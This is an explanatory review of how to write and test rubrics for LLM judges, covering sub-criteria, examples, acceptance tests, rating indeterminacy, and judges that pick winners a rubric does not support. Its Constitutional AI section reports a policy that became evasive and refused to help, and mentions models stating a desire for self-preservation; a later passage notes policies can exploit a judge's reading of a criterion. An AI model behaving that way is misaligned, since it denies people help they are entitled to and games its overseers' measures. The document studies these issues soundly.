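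Splitting a criterion into sub-criteria does not reliably improve agreement between judges. When Han and Kim presented rubrics for news summaries as lists of sub-criteria, without otherwise rewriting them, Krippendorff's alpha among five judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556.

Automatic measures of rubric quality can favour merged criteria, even though these are harder to grade. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, the retitled version of *RIFT*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that merging criteria raised their average relevance score. A merged criterion scores higher because it touches on more of the task's objectives. Someone who uses such a score to choose between two versions of a rubric may therefore choose the more ambiguous one.

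### Evidence on examples, context and separate calls

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how several edits to a rubric affect a judge's agreement with people. They used student essays on three topics, which human raters had scored on 13 criteria in all, and responses to instructions, which experts had graded with yes-or-no questions. The raters and experts used the original rubrics, and only the judges saw the edited versions.

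The judge graded all the criteria in one call, each criterion in its own call, or each in its own call with extra context and three examples (one high-scoring, one medium-scoring and one low-scoring). The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is interpreted like Spearman's. The essay figures are averages over the 13 criteria.

| Judge and task | One call for all | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
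|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, essays | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

On essays, GPT-4o gained from the examples and context but hardly at all from separate calls, while Llama showed the reverse. On instructions, both judges improved greatly with separate calls. They answered "yes" far too often when all the questions were in one call. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an early impression carries over from one criterion to the next.

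The examples may have helped less on instructions because they came from other tasks with different questions. In the essay experiment, the examples answered the same writing prompt and were scored with the same rubric. This suggests choosing anchors from responses to the same prompt, or at least a very similar one. Since Huynh and colleagues added examples and context together, the experiment can't show which helped GPT-4o.

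More examples do not always improve an LLM judge's agreement with people. The original overall rubrics for essays had 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. On the two topics where agreement fell, the original examples came with explanations of their scores, and those explanations may have been what helped.

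Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement. They base this on GPT-4o's scores. For the essay topic with the most complicated overall rubric, these agreed with human scores more on most individual criteria than on the overall score. For the two topics with simpler overall rubrics, they agreed less on most criteria than on the overall score. Llama did not show this pattern. When it graded all the criteria in one call, its scores agreed with human scores less on every criterion than on the overall score, for all three topics. The topics also differed in other ways, so the effect of complexity remains uncertain.

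#### Short examples and long elaborations

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of including examples in criteria. Their benchmark has 2,593 human-written criteria, and they compared versions with and without a few words of illustration in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. For yes-or-no verdicts, the examples raised macro-F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points, depending on which research system had written the reports. The gains are small and reported without a margin of error, but they appeared for all three systems and under both grading scales.

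They then had a language model rewrite the criteria with more qualifiers and examples. Macro-F1 fell by about 20 points, for example from 0.760 to 0.564. With two possible verdicts, random guessing would score roughly 0.5, so with the longer criteria the judge matched people's verdicts little better than chance.

Sharma and colleagues think the model changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The annotators probably graded with the original wording. If so, the judge was in effect applying different criteria from theirs, and the result is a warning about rewrites that add requirements, not about length alone.

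Han and Kim's results support this explanation. They told a model to rewrite whole rubrics once without adding anything new, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three of their datasets. A model can apparently rephrase a rubric safely under that restriction, but doing so did not improve agreement.

### Dropping a criterion

If no edit works, the author can delete the item. Chen and colleagues' filter deletes criteria that judges disagree on too often, which reduces coverage. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which builds rubrics from experts' comments on documents, is more cautious. Its instructions are to sharpen the boundaries between existing criteria before adding new ones, and to remove or merge criteria only if they duplicate each other or repeatedly contribute nothing distinct, not just to shorten the rubric.

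By that standard, "complete" should stay in the ibuprofen rubric unless another criterion already covers the main risks. Deleting it would end the disagreement, but a response could then leave out kidney damage without losing points.

### A controlled test of clearer wording

Many of these edits are meant to make judges agree more with each other, on the assumption that they will then also agree more with people. Han and Kim tested this assumption in *Agreement Without Alignment*, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before collecting any verdicts for the evaluation. Their procedure used no human labels to choose or edit criteria, so a developer could in principle run it on any rubric.

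They used three datasets with existing human ratings:

- SummEval contains news summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Han and Kim used 400 of them.
- HealthBench supplied 1,000 cases, with the physicians' majority verdict as the human label and ties excluded.
- USR Topical-Chat contains chatbot replies that three annotators rated on six qualities. Han and Kim used 360 of them.

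An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, broke the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller clauses. Together with HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which stayed unchanged, this made 75 clauses. Five judges then graded a fifth of the data, clause by clause. Three were Claude models of different sizes, and the other two were small models from OpenAI and Google.

For each clause, Han and Kim counted how often pairs of judges gave opposite verdicts. They selected the most disputed clauses under each quality, up to five and never more than half of that quality's clauses, for a total of 23. The editor rewrote each of these once, after seeing the responses the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

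As a control, the editor rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from those not selected, following the same instructions and the same rule for adding examples. The judges then graded the remaining four-fifths of the data with six versions of the rubric, including the original, the one with disputed clauses rewritten and the control.

The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero.

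| Dataset | Alpha between judges, against original | Alpha between judges, against control | Agreement with people, against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

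The last column uses Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR, so its rows can't be compared with each other. On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Neither of the other datasets showed an increase in alpha that met the standard. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons.

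#### Why the control matters

On SummEval, rewriting the 23 disputed clauses raised agreement between judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. The control, which made the same kind of edits to 23 other clauses, ended at 0.572, even though 16 of its clauses had examples, compared with 12 of the disputed ones. The improvement therefore came from choosing the right clauses rather than from adding examples or detail to any clause.

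The control does not prove that the disputed clauses were ambiguous. There was more disagreement about them to begin with, so an edit had more to remove. A rewrite could raise alpha either by settling a real ambiguity or by imposing an arbitrary rule.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after the editor rewrote disputed clauses than after it rewrote the control's randomly chosen ones, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.012 on USR and 0.007 on HealthBench. All the intervals include zero, though SummEval's only just does. Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor without human labels can't tell which reading the annotators had in mind. It may choose a different one, and stating the wrong reading clearly will make judges consistently wrong.

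#### What the test leaves open

The lack of an effect on HealthBench is weak evidence that rewriting can't help there. The editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the cases, and found no suitable examples for any of them. On USR, the judges agreed well on several qualities before any editing.

The SummEval result leaves open whether clearer wording affects agreement with people, because its interval is compatible with a small gain or a slightly larger loss. Han and Kim tried only one editor and one round of editing. The editor belonged to the same model family as three of the judges, which may have made its wording easier for those judges to follow. They did not test giving the editor a few human labels. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

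Agreement between judges rose after the rewrite, but some judges became less consistent with themselves. On SummEval, repeated ratings differed less often for the two small models from OpenAI and Google, but more often for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Opus, the share of repeated ratings that differed rose from 8.6% to 11.3%.

### Criteria that change as people grade

One difficulty with human labels is that people's standards can change as they label. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria and checks them against the user's grades. The practitioners evaluated a model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

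Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", which came up only because the outputs differed on it. One participant admitted to failing an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

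Shankar and colleagues concluded that people can't fully determine the criteria until they have judged some outputs. Their study was small, covered one task, and didn't measure how much the criteria improved when participants changed them. Participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realised what they needed, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model.

Revision is a normal part of writing a rubric in later tools. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a program that derives scoring rules by comparing outputs with the same score and outputs with different scores. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) revises rubrics during training by adding criteria as the policy's responses reveal new weaknesses. The added criteria included requirements for evidence and practical advice, but some were also vague, such as "avoids over-specification and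 over-enumeration".

Drift in raters' standards can look like a change in the quality of what they rate. To correct for this, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had participants rate research ideas in two waves, with some unchanged ideas in both. The researchers then subtracted each person's change in rating on the unchanged ideas from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI-generated ideas.

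### An acceptance test for a rewrite

A rewrite should replace the original criterion only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to the intended ones on responses the author did not use while editing, so the author needs to set some responses aside before drafting. Responses from the same conversation or source text should go into the same group, as they did in Han and Kim's study, so that the test set doesn't contain near-copies of the drafting material. The test set should include borderline responses, since the wording rarely matters for the others.

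At least two qualified people should label these responses without seeing any judge's verdicts. They need a plain statement of what the author wants the criterion to achieve, along with any original annotation instructions. Their labels could reflect several readings if they used only the ambiguous wording, and if they used only the rewrite, they might agree with the judge because both were following a mistaken rule that the rewrite introduced. Having them label a few responses at both the beginning and the end will show whether their standards have shifted.

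The judge then grades the same responses with the original criterion and with the rewrite, in fresh calls. Regrading with the original shows how many verdicts change by chance. If the author is revising a whole rubric, they can also have the same editor rewrite a few undisputed criteria, as Han and Kim did, to see whether it mattered which criteria were rewritten.

Suppose the judge's verdicts on "complete" match the human labels on 78 of 100 responses with the original wording and on 86 with the rewrite. The same gain could come from different patterns of change:

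| Pattern | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Chance of a split this uneven if the rewrite made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| B | 14 | 6 | 12% |

The last column comes from a sign test, which treats each changed verdict as a coin toss. Pattern A is fairly good evidence of improvement. Pattern B is weaker evidence, and the author should read the six verdicts that the rewrite made wrong. If most of them concern good answers that name a risk missing from the list, the threshold is too rigid.

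The author should also check that the judge responds to the new wording. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually kept its verdict even when they reversed the criterion, so a more careful definition probably wouldn't have changed its verdicts either. Mehta and colleagues check this by editing a response so that the correct verdict changes, then confirming that the judge's verdict changes too. To test "complete", the author could delete the sentence about kidney damage from the detailed answer, leaving only one named risk.

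In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat a substantially reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check. They check a judge by making trivial changes to its instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. For a pass/fail criterion, it is enough to count the verdicts that change.

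The author should decide in advance how large an improvement in human agreement would justify the rewrite, and treat agreement between judges as secondary. If the rewrite falls short, the author keeps the original in use while drafting another version. That version should be tested on new held-out responses, because the author has seen the old ones.

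## Deciding when to leave a criterion broad

The rewritten criterion for "complete" lists three risks, and stomach bleeding is not one of them, so a response that warns of it gets no credit for the warning. A judge using the original wording could have given credit. Every specific criterion has gaps like this, because its author can list only what they thought of in advance. Also, if qualified people disagree about whether the referral is "safe", a definition that makes one verdict correct makes the author's preference look like a fact about the response.

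These are good reasons to leave a criterion broad, as long as it allows several right answers and the judge can apply it well.

### Responses with more than one right rating

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a rater finds more than one rating reasonable. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur within one person. For example, a pharmacist might think that the referral meets the "safe" criterion on one reading and fails it on another, and that both readings are fair.

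Most agreement studies make raters choose one verdict even when they are in doubt, which is called forced choice. People and LLM judges may handle that doubt differently. If people tend to choose "met" and a judge tends to choose "not met", their verdicts will conflict even though they see the response the same way.

The alternative is to ask raters to mark every rating they find reasonable. For a criterion judged met or not met, this gives three possible answers: only "met", only "not met", or both. Suppose 20 pharmacists rate the referral on "safe", and a developer runs two judges 20 times each under both sets of instructions:

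| Rater | Only "met" | Only "not met" | Both | Forced choice: "met" / "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 8 | 6 | 6 | 11 / 9 |
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 / 12 |
| Judge B | 11 | 9 | 0 | 11 / 9 |

Under forced choice, judge B matches the pharmacists exactly, while judge A's majority verdict is the opposite of theirs, so a developer would choose B. But A assesses the response as the pharmacists do, and differs only in choosing "not met" whenever it finds both verdicts reasonable.

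To compare the full answers, Guerdan and colleagues calculate how often each rating appears among those marked reasonable. For the pharmacists, "met" appears in 14 of 20 answers (0.70) and "not met" in 12 (0.60). The shares can add up to more than 1 because some raters mark both. The judge's error is the squared difference between its shares and the human ones, added up over the ratings and averaged over the responses:

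$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\left(h_{ik}-j_{ik}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of responses, and $h_{ik}$ and $j_{ik}$ are the human and judge shares for rating *k* on response *i*. On the referral, judge A's error is 0 and judge B's is (0.70 − 0.55)² + (0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.045.

The difference matters when someone acts on the verdicts. Suppose a health service withholds a response if at least half of its pharmacists think "safe" could reasonably be marked "not met". The pharmacists' share for "not met" is 0.60, so the service should withhold the referral. Judge A would withhold it too, but judge B, with a share of 0.45, would let it through.

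The pharmacists could also have split 11–9 if none of them had been in doubt, or if all 20 had been, so more forced-choice data would not reveal the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't determine from forced choices which ratings people find reasonable unless the options include one for every combination of ratings.

#### How large the effect is

Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by the alternative method. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, Mistral Small made the most human-like decisions about toxic text but ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

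These figures depend on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to construct the human answers by assuming a probability that a person who chose the negative rating also found the positive one reasonable. They repeated the analysis over a range of probabilities taken from the judges, whose own values varied widely. For the fluency of summaries, the judges' values ran from 0.10 to 0.53.

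One forced-choice method did almost as well as the new one when the assumed probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3. It compared the full distribution of human verdicts with the judge's, instead of reducing each to a majority. An author may therefore need the extra ratings only for criteria on which people are often undecided. The study doesn't measure how common those criteria are.

#### Whether this is a reason to stay broad

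The study supports broad criteria less than it seems to. Its first recommendation is to specify the rating task fully wherever possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. That instruction tells raters how to record doubt but doesn't define "safe". A rubric writer who can't change the options can instead ask raters to mark every reasonable one, though this takes them more effort. For an existing forced-choice dataset, having people rate about 100 responses both ways, by choosing one option and by marking every reasonable one, recovered most of the benefit.

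Some doubt about how to apply a criterion should be resolved. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) distinguish tasks that lack the information needed to settle on one interpretation from tasks that do not specify where the cutoff lies. The case for leaving a criterion broad is stronger when raters know all the facts and still find both verdicts defensible.

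### General principles and specific ones

A broad criterion also relies on the judge to apply a general aim sensibly. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this from Anthropic, compared detailed principles with the instruction to do what is best for humanity.

A large model used one principle to choose the better of two responses to a question. A second model, called a preference model, then learned from these choices to score any response. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The other had nine principles, all variations on the good of humanity. In the cleanest comparison, the questions and responses were the same, so only the principles differed.

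The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. They worked less well on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. A model that has to infer what an aim implies is more likely to miss the less obvious implications.

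But the general principles also covered problems that nobody had listed. With a broad set of questions, the resulting preference model detected ordinary harmful responses better than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Of five preference models, ranging from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, only the largest learned the general principles well enough to detect the traits reliably. This result is often cited as a reason to give broad instructions only to capable models. However, the model that applied the principles was the same size throughout, so the experiment shows how large a preference model had to be to learn that model's choices, not how capable a judge has to be to make them. Larger preference models also did better with specific principles, and little can be inferred about current models from the size threshold.

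Kundu and colleagues then used the preference models as rewards. A policy trained on the general principles and human helpfulness data was about as helpful as one trained with a longer constitution, and nearly as harmless. Without the helpfulness data, the policy became evasive after about 250 training steps.

Whether the evasive policy was "harmless" depended on the measure. Crowdworkers were told to penalise evasive answers, and their ratings of the policy's harmlessness fell late in training. The policy scored as the least harmful of the three on an automatic measure of harmfulness that did not penalise evasiveness. The broad aim did not specify whether refusing to help counts as harmless.

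Kundu and colleagues conclude that general and specific principles are both useful, and that specific ones give finer control over particular harms. They also see a "potentially huge problem" in a general principle leaving its interpretation to the model. That interpretation depends on the training data and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a developer may find it hard to detect the resulting bias before releasing the model.

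### One score for the whole rubric

A rubric writer can also keep the criteria specific and let the judge decide only how to combine them, as Gunjal and colleagues did in the variant where the judge gave one rating for the whole rubric. They describe fixed weights as hard to tune and sometimes brittle, but say that separate verdicts give more control and are easier to interpret. Policies scored 38.8% on a HealthBench subset when the rubrics had no importance labels and 37.2% when they had them. The difference is too small to show that the labels do harm, but they were evidently unnecessary.

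The single-rating judge still had a specific list to work from. The closest test of a truly broad criterion is Gunjal and colleagues' baseline, in which the judge rated the overall quality of a response with no rubric. The table compares policies trained on the same HealthBench prompts with different guidance for the judge, which always gave one rating:

| Guidance for the judge in training | Policy's HealthBench score |
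|---|---|
| Rate overall quality | 23.9% |
| Compare with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The policy trained with the broadest instruction scored lowest on HealthBench, by almost 8 points. HealthBench grades with specific rubrics, which favours policies trained on similar ones, so the gap may overstate the difference in quality.

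The experiment supports letting a judge weigh specific criteria together, but it doesn't support replacing them with a broad one. It measures the trained policy rather than the judge's accuracy, so a developer who needs an accurate verdict on each criterion may still want the separate calls that helped judges in Huynh and colleagues' experiments, even if a single rating makes a better reward.

Weaker judges may need a rubric more. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the comparison between a rubric and a plain rating with four judges. The rubric improved the policy by 4.7 points with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain was 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter version, 0.8 with the 32-billion-parameter version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so it did not shrink steadily as the judges became stronger.

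### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

Developers of leading models have also moved some decisions from detailed rules to judgment. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness means understanding what people intend and value, not just following their instructions literally.

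According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style. It reasoned that good style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences, so the user's feedback and context are better evidence than a general rule. The same reasoning applies to a criterion such as "has an appropriate tone", because any fixed definition would suit only some users.

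OpenAI still kept some firmer rules. For example, a model must answer questions objectively even if the user seems to want a particular view. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the absolute prohibitions had not changed and that the document was similar overall in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give no guidance on hard cases. Anchors in a rubric can have the same problem, because an example that passes under every reading of "safe" doesn't show a judge which reading to use.

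The Model Spec guides the model that writes the response, not a judge that grades it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow it yet. The revision therefore shows what OpenAI thinks should be left to judgment, but not how well that works. One of its examples suggests a safeguard for broad criteria. If a user has said that predictable hours matter to them and later asks for help comparing job offers, the model may assume that this is still true, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. A judge could likewise state how it interpreted a criterion, so that the rubric's author can object.

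### What a judge loses without a reference answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides evidence against both long criteria and unaided judgment. Six configurations of two inexpensive models graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the scoring guide and had the same judges regrade the same answers.

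Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and 0 if scores depend only on who graded. Reliability was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria and score levels made little difference. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks.

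Without the official answer, the judges could still separate strong answers from weak ones on a mathematics question and one civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that they could only check against the official answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their previous size. The amount of reasoning the judges did also began to matter, and those that reasoned less moved further from the original scores. With a broad instruction, a judge therefore has to solve the problem itself before it can grade a solution.

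This doesn't mean that an author can always replace criteria with a model answer. Three of the twelve questions were writing tasks with no official answer, and the essay scores barely differed under any condition, even with 26 score levels. Either the essays were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. No human examiners graded the answers, so the study measures consistency, not correctness. Lin also didn't test stronger judges without the official answer, where they would be most likely to show an advantage.

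By contrast, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written from reference answers produced a better policy than the reference answers themselves. The type of task may explain the difference, since an exam question usually has a settled answer, while medical advice can be good without resembling the reference. A judge that compares the short answer about ibuprofen with a reference answer recommending paracetamol might penalise it for omitting the recommendation, even if the author doesn't consider that essential.

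Lin's study also shows why agreement figures can mislead when a criterion is broad. On six other questions, whose sources published no scoring criteria, the judges differed by about as much as on most questions with criteria. But they gave all six models' answers similar marks, which did little to distinguish the models. A judge that gives almost everything 85% looks consistent when it grades the same answers again, but its scores are little use for choosing a model or training one.

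### The judge's unstated standard

If a judge settles on one reading of a broad criterion by default, as models did on the Thai bar exam, the other readings have no effect on its verdicts. Rating indeterminacy is therefore a reason to leave a criterion broad only if the judge can report that both verdicts are reasonable.

A broad criterion also makes it harder to trace the reason for a rating. Suppose the referral's overall rating falls from 7 to 4 after a developer replaces the judge. The new judge may have lowered the rating because the referral lacks a warning or because it doesn't suggest an alternative painkiller, and the developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. With separate criteria, the developer could see which verdict changed. An explanation from the judge helps, but it may leave out the assumption that decided the rating.

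### Conditions for each choice

| Condition | Favours a broad criterion | Favours a specific criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A wrong verdict costs little, or a person reviews doubtful cases | A wrong verdict could cause harm, or someone must justify it |
| Source of the doubt | Qualified people know the facts and still defend both verdicts | They agree once the wording or context is clear |
| Judge | It matches people on this criterion, including borderline responses | It is weak, or nobody has compared it with people |
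| Reference answer | One exists and covers what a good response needs | None exists, or good responses can differ from it |
| Use of the score | Evaluation that can record "both reasonable" | Reward for training a policy |

When the stakes are high, the author should usually write specific criteria, even if other conditions favor broad ones, because the author has to be able to explain why a response passed. The author can still specify only the few requirements that a response must meet and leave the rest of its quality to a broad criterion.

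Whether a criterion can stay broad depends on both the judge and the reference answer. Even an inexpensive judge may need few detailed criteria if it has a good reference answer. Without one, a strong judge may still apply a broad criterion well to questions it can solve, but the rubric writer needs human labels to check this. If people can't tell the responses apart either, adding score levels is unlikely to help.

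There is a stronger reason to make a criterion specific when it will be used as a reward. An evaluator can report that raters found both verdicts reasonable, but a training algorithm needs a number, so someone has to decide what score to give when the verdict is in doubt. A policy can also exploit whichever reading the judge accepts, so a criterion that worked well for comparing finished models needs to be checked again before it is used as a reward.

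For the ibuprofen rubric, this suggests writing a specific criterion that requires a warning about kidney damage, because omitting the warning could hurt someone and a judge can check the text for it. "Explains the risk in a way this user can follow" could stay broad in an evaluation that lets raters record that both verdicts are reasonable. A definition based on sentence length or reading age would be easier to apply, but it would fail some explanations that the user understands.

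## Saying how criteria trade off against each other

Even if the author has clarified every criterion in the ibuprofen rubric and all the judges return the same verdicts, the rubric may not determine which response is better, because one response can win on some criteria and lose on others. Unless the rubric specifies how to weigh the criteria, anyone who picks a winner has to add their own rule.

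### When a rubric supports a winner

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues) uses the example question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two. Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
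| Selects one option | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score, A to B** | | | **0.70 to 0.30** | **0.30 to 0.70** |

A wins under the first weighting and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so it doesn't determine the winner. Equal weights would not help, because they give a tie.

To define support in general, let $x_k$ be 1 if only A meets criterion *k*, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are level. Let *W* be the set of weightings that the rubric permits, each adding up to 1. A's lead over B then lies in the interval

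$$\left[\min_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

The rubric supports a response only if every permitted weighting favours it. The whole interval must be above zero for A, or below zero for B. For the campus question, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so the rubric supports neither.

If a rubric specifies only that every criterion has some positive weight, a judge can safely rank response A above response B only if A is better on at least one criterion and worse on none (the strict Pareto rule). If A is worse on even one criterion, B wins under a weighting that puts nearly all the weight on that criterion.

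### Judges that name a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't support and doesn't state the extra premise that verdict needs. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's reasoning or intent.

TradeoffBench tests for this with 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, length and a required word. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer is better than the other on at least one of these criteria.

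In the main test, six open models saw only a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, without the criteria's names. The instructions required them to return "underdetermined" for any conflict and forbade weights, priorities and majority voting. With reasoning turned off or absent, GLM-4-9B still named a winner in 81% of the conflicts, and the other five models did so in 9% to 26%. All six were correct on every pair without a conflict, so they could read the lists.

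Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers. Only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported choices stayed the same, and all 577 followed the forbidden majority rule. Most of the other choices depended on which answer came first. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, named a winner only when the answer with more criteria in its favour was listed first.

| Test | Conflicts on which the judge named a winner |
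|---|---|
| Six models without reasoning, bare lists | 9–81% of 1,345 |
| Three models without reasoning, every possible list | 21% of 9,720 |
| The same three models with reasoning | 2 of 9,720 |
| GPT-6.1-sol with reasoning, response texts, Pareto rule stated | 0 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1-sol with reasoning, response texts, no trade-off rule | 44% of 400 |

Reasoning therefore nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Layout also mattered. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when the information was in a list with word labels, but in only 8% when it was in a table.

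In the last test, GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, compared the answers themselves and could choose "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 of 400 cases and did not state its premise in 119 of those (29.8% of all cases). It named a winner in 5% of conflicts where each answer led on one criterion, and in 96% of those where one answer led on four criteria and the other on one. Whenever it named a winner and one answer led on more criteria, it chose that answer.

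Counting the criteria each response meets is a reasonable default if they matter equally, but here it could favour a wrong answer that is short, well formatted and contains the required word. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, which may partly explain why some were missing. The model stated its premises more often when it judged realistic responses. On pairs from MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons, it stated a premise for 29 of the 36 winners it named when criteria conflicted.

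Judges may also make different assumptions even when they know what the criteria mean. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges agreed on every attribute that both had judged consistently, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different overall winners in 14.5% of cases.

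Different priorities don't explain all disagreement between judges. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons on average, but only 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for the correctness of the final answer.

### Whose verdicts go into the rule

A stated rule may still give a result that a particular person wouldn't choose. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref without using a judge. In that dataset, four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. The researchers applied the Pareto rule to one rater's criterion scores and checked the result against that rater's overall preference.

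They then replaced the rater's own criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores. The rule and the overall preference stayed the same:

| Source of the criterion scores | Winner opposite to the rater's preference |
|---|---|
| The rater | 16 of 2,707 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three raters | 780 of 2,707 (28.8%) |

Using one other rater's scores instead of an average gave a similar result in a separate comparison (29.9% against 0.6%), so averaging was not the cause. The 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is, because the same rater scored the criteria and chose an overall favourite, and may have adjusted the scores to fit that choice. The 28.8% also includes ordinary differences in taste between raters.

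Even so, a judge could apply the rule perfectly and still choose the response that the intended rater likes less, because it scored "helpful" or "truthful" differently from the rater. For example, GPT-6.1-sol judged 23 MultiPref pairs under an explicit Pareto rule. All four raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted on these pairs, but the model named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Each of those verdicts followed from the model's own criterion scores, which showed no conflict.

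### What a declared trade-off adds

A second audit measured what happens when the author does declare a trade-off. It used HUMAINE, a dataset that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants in the US and UK talked to two anonymous chatbots at once, then compared them on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner.

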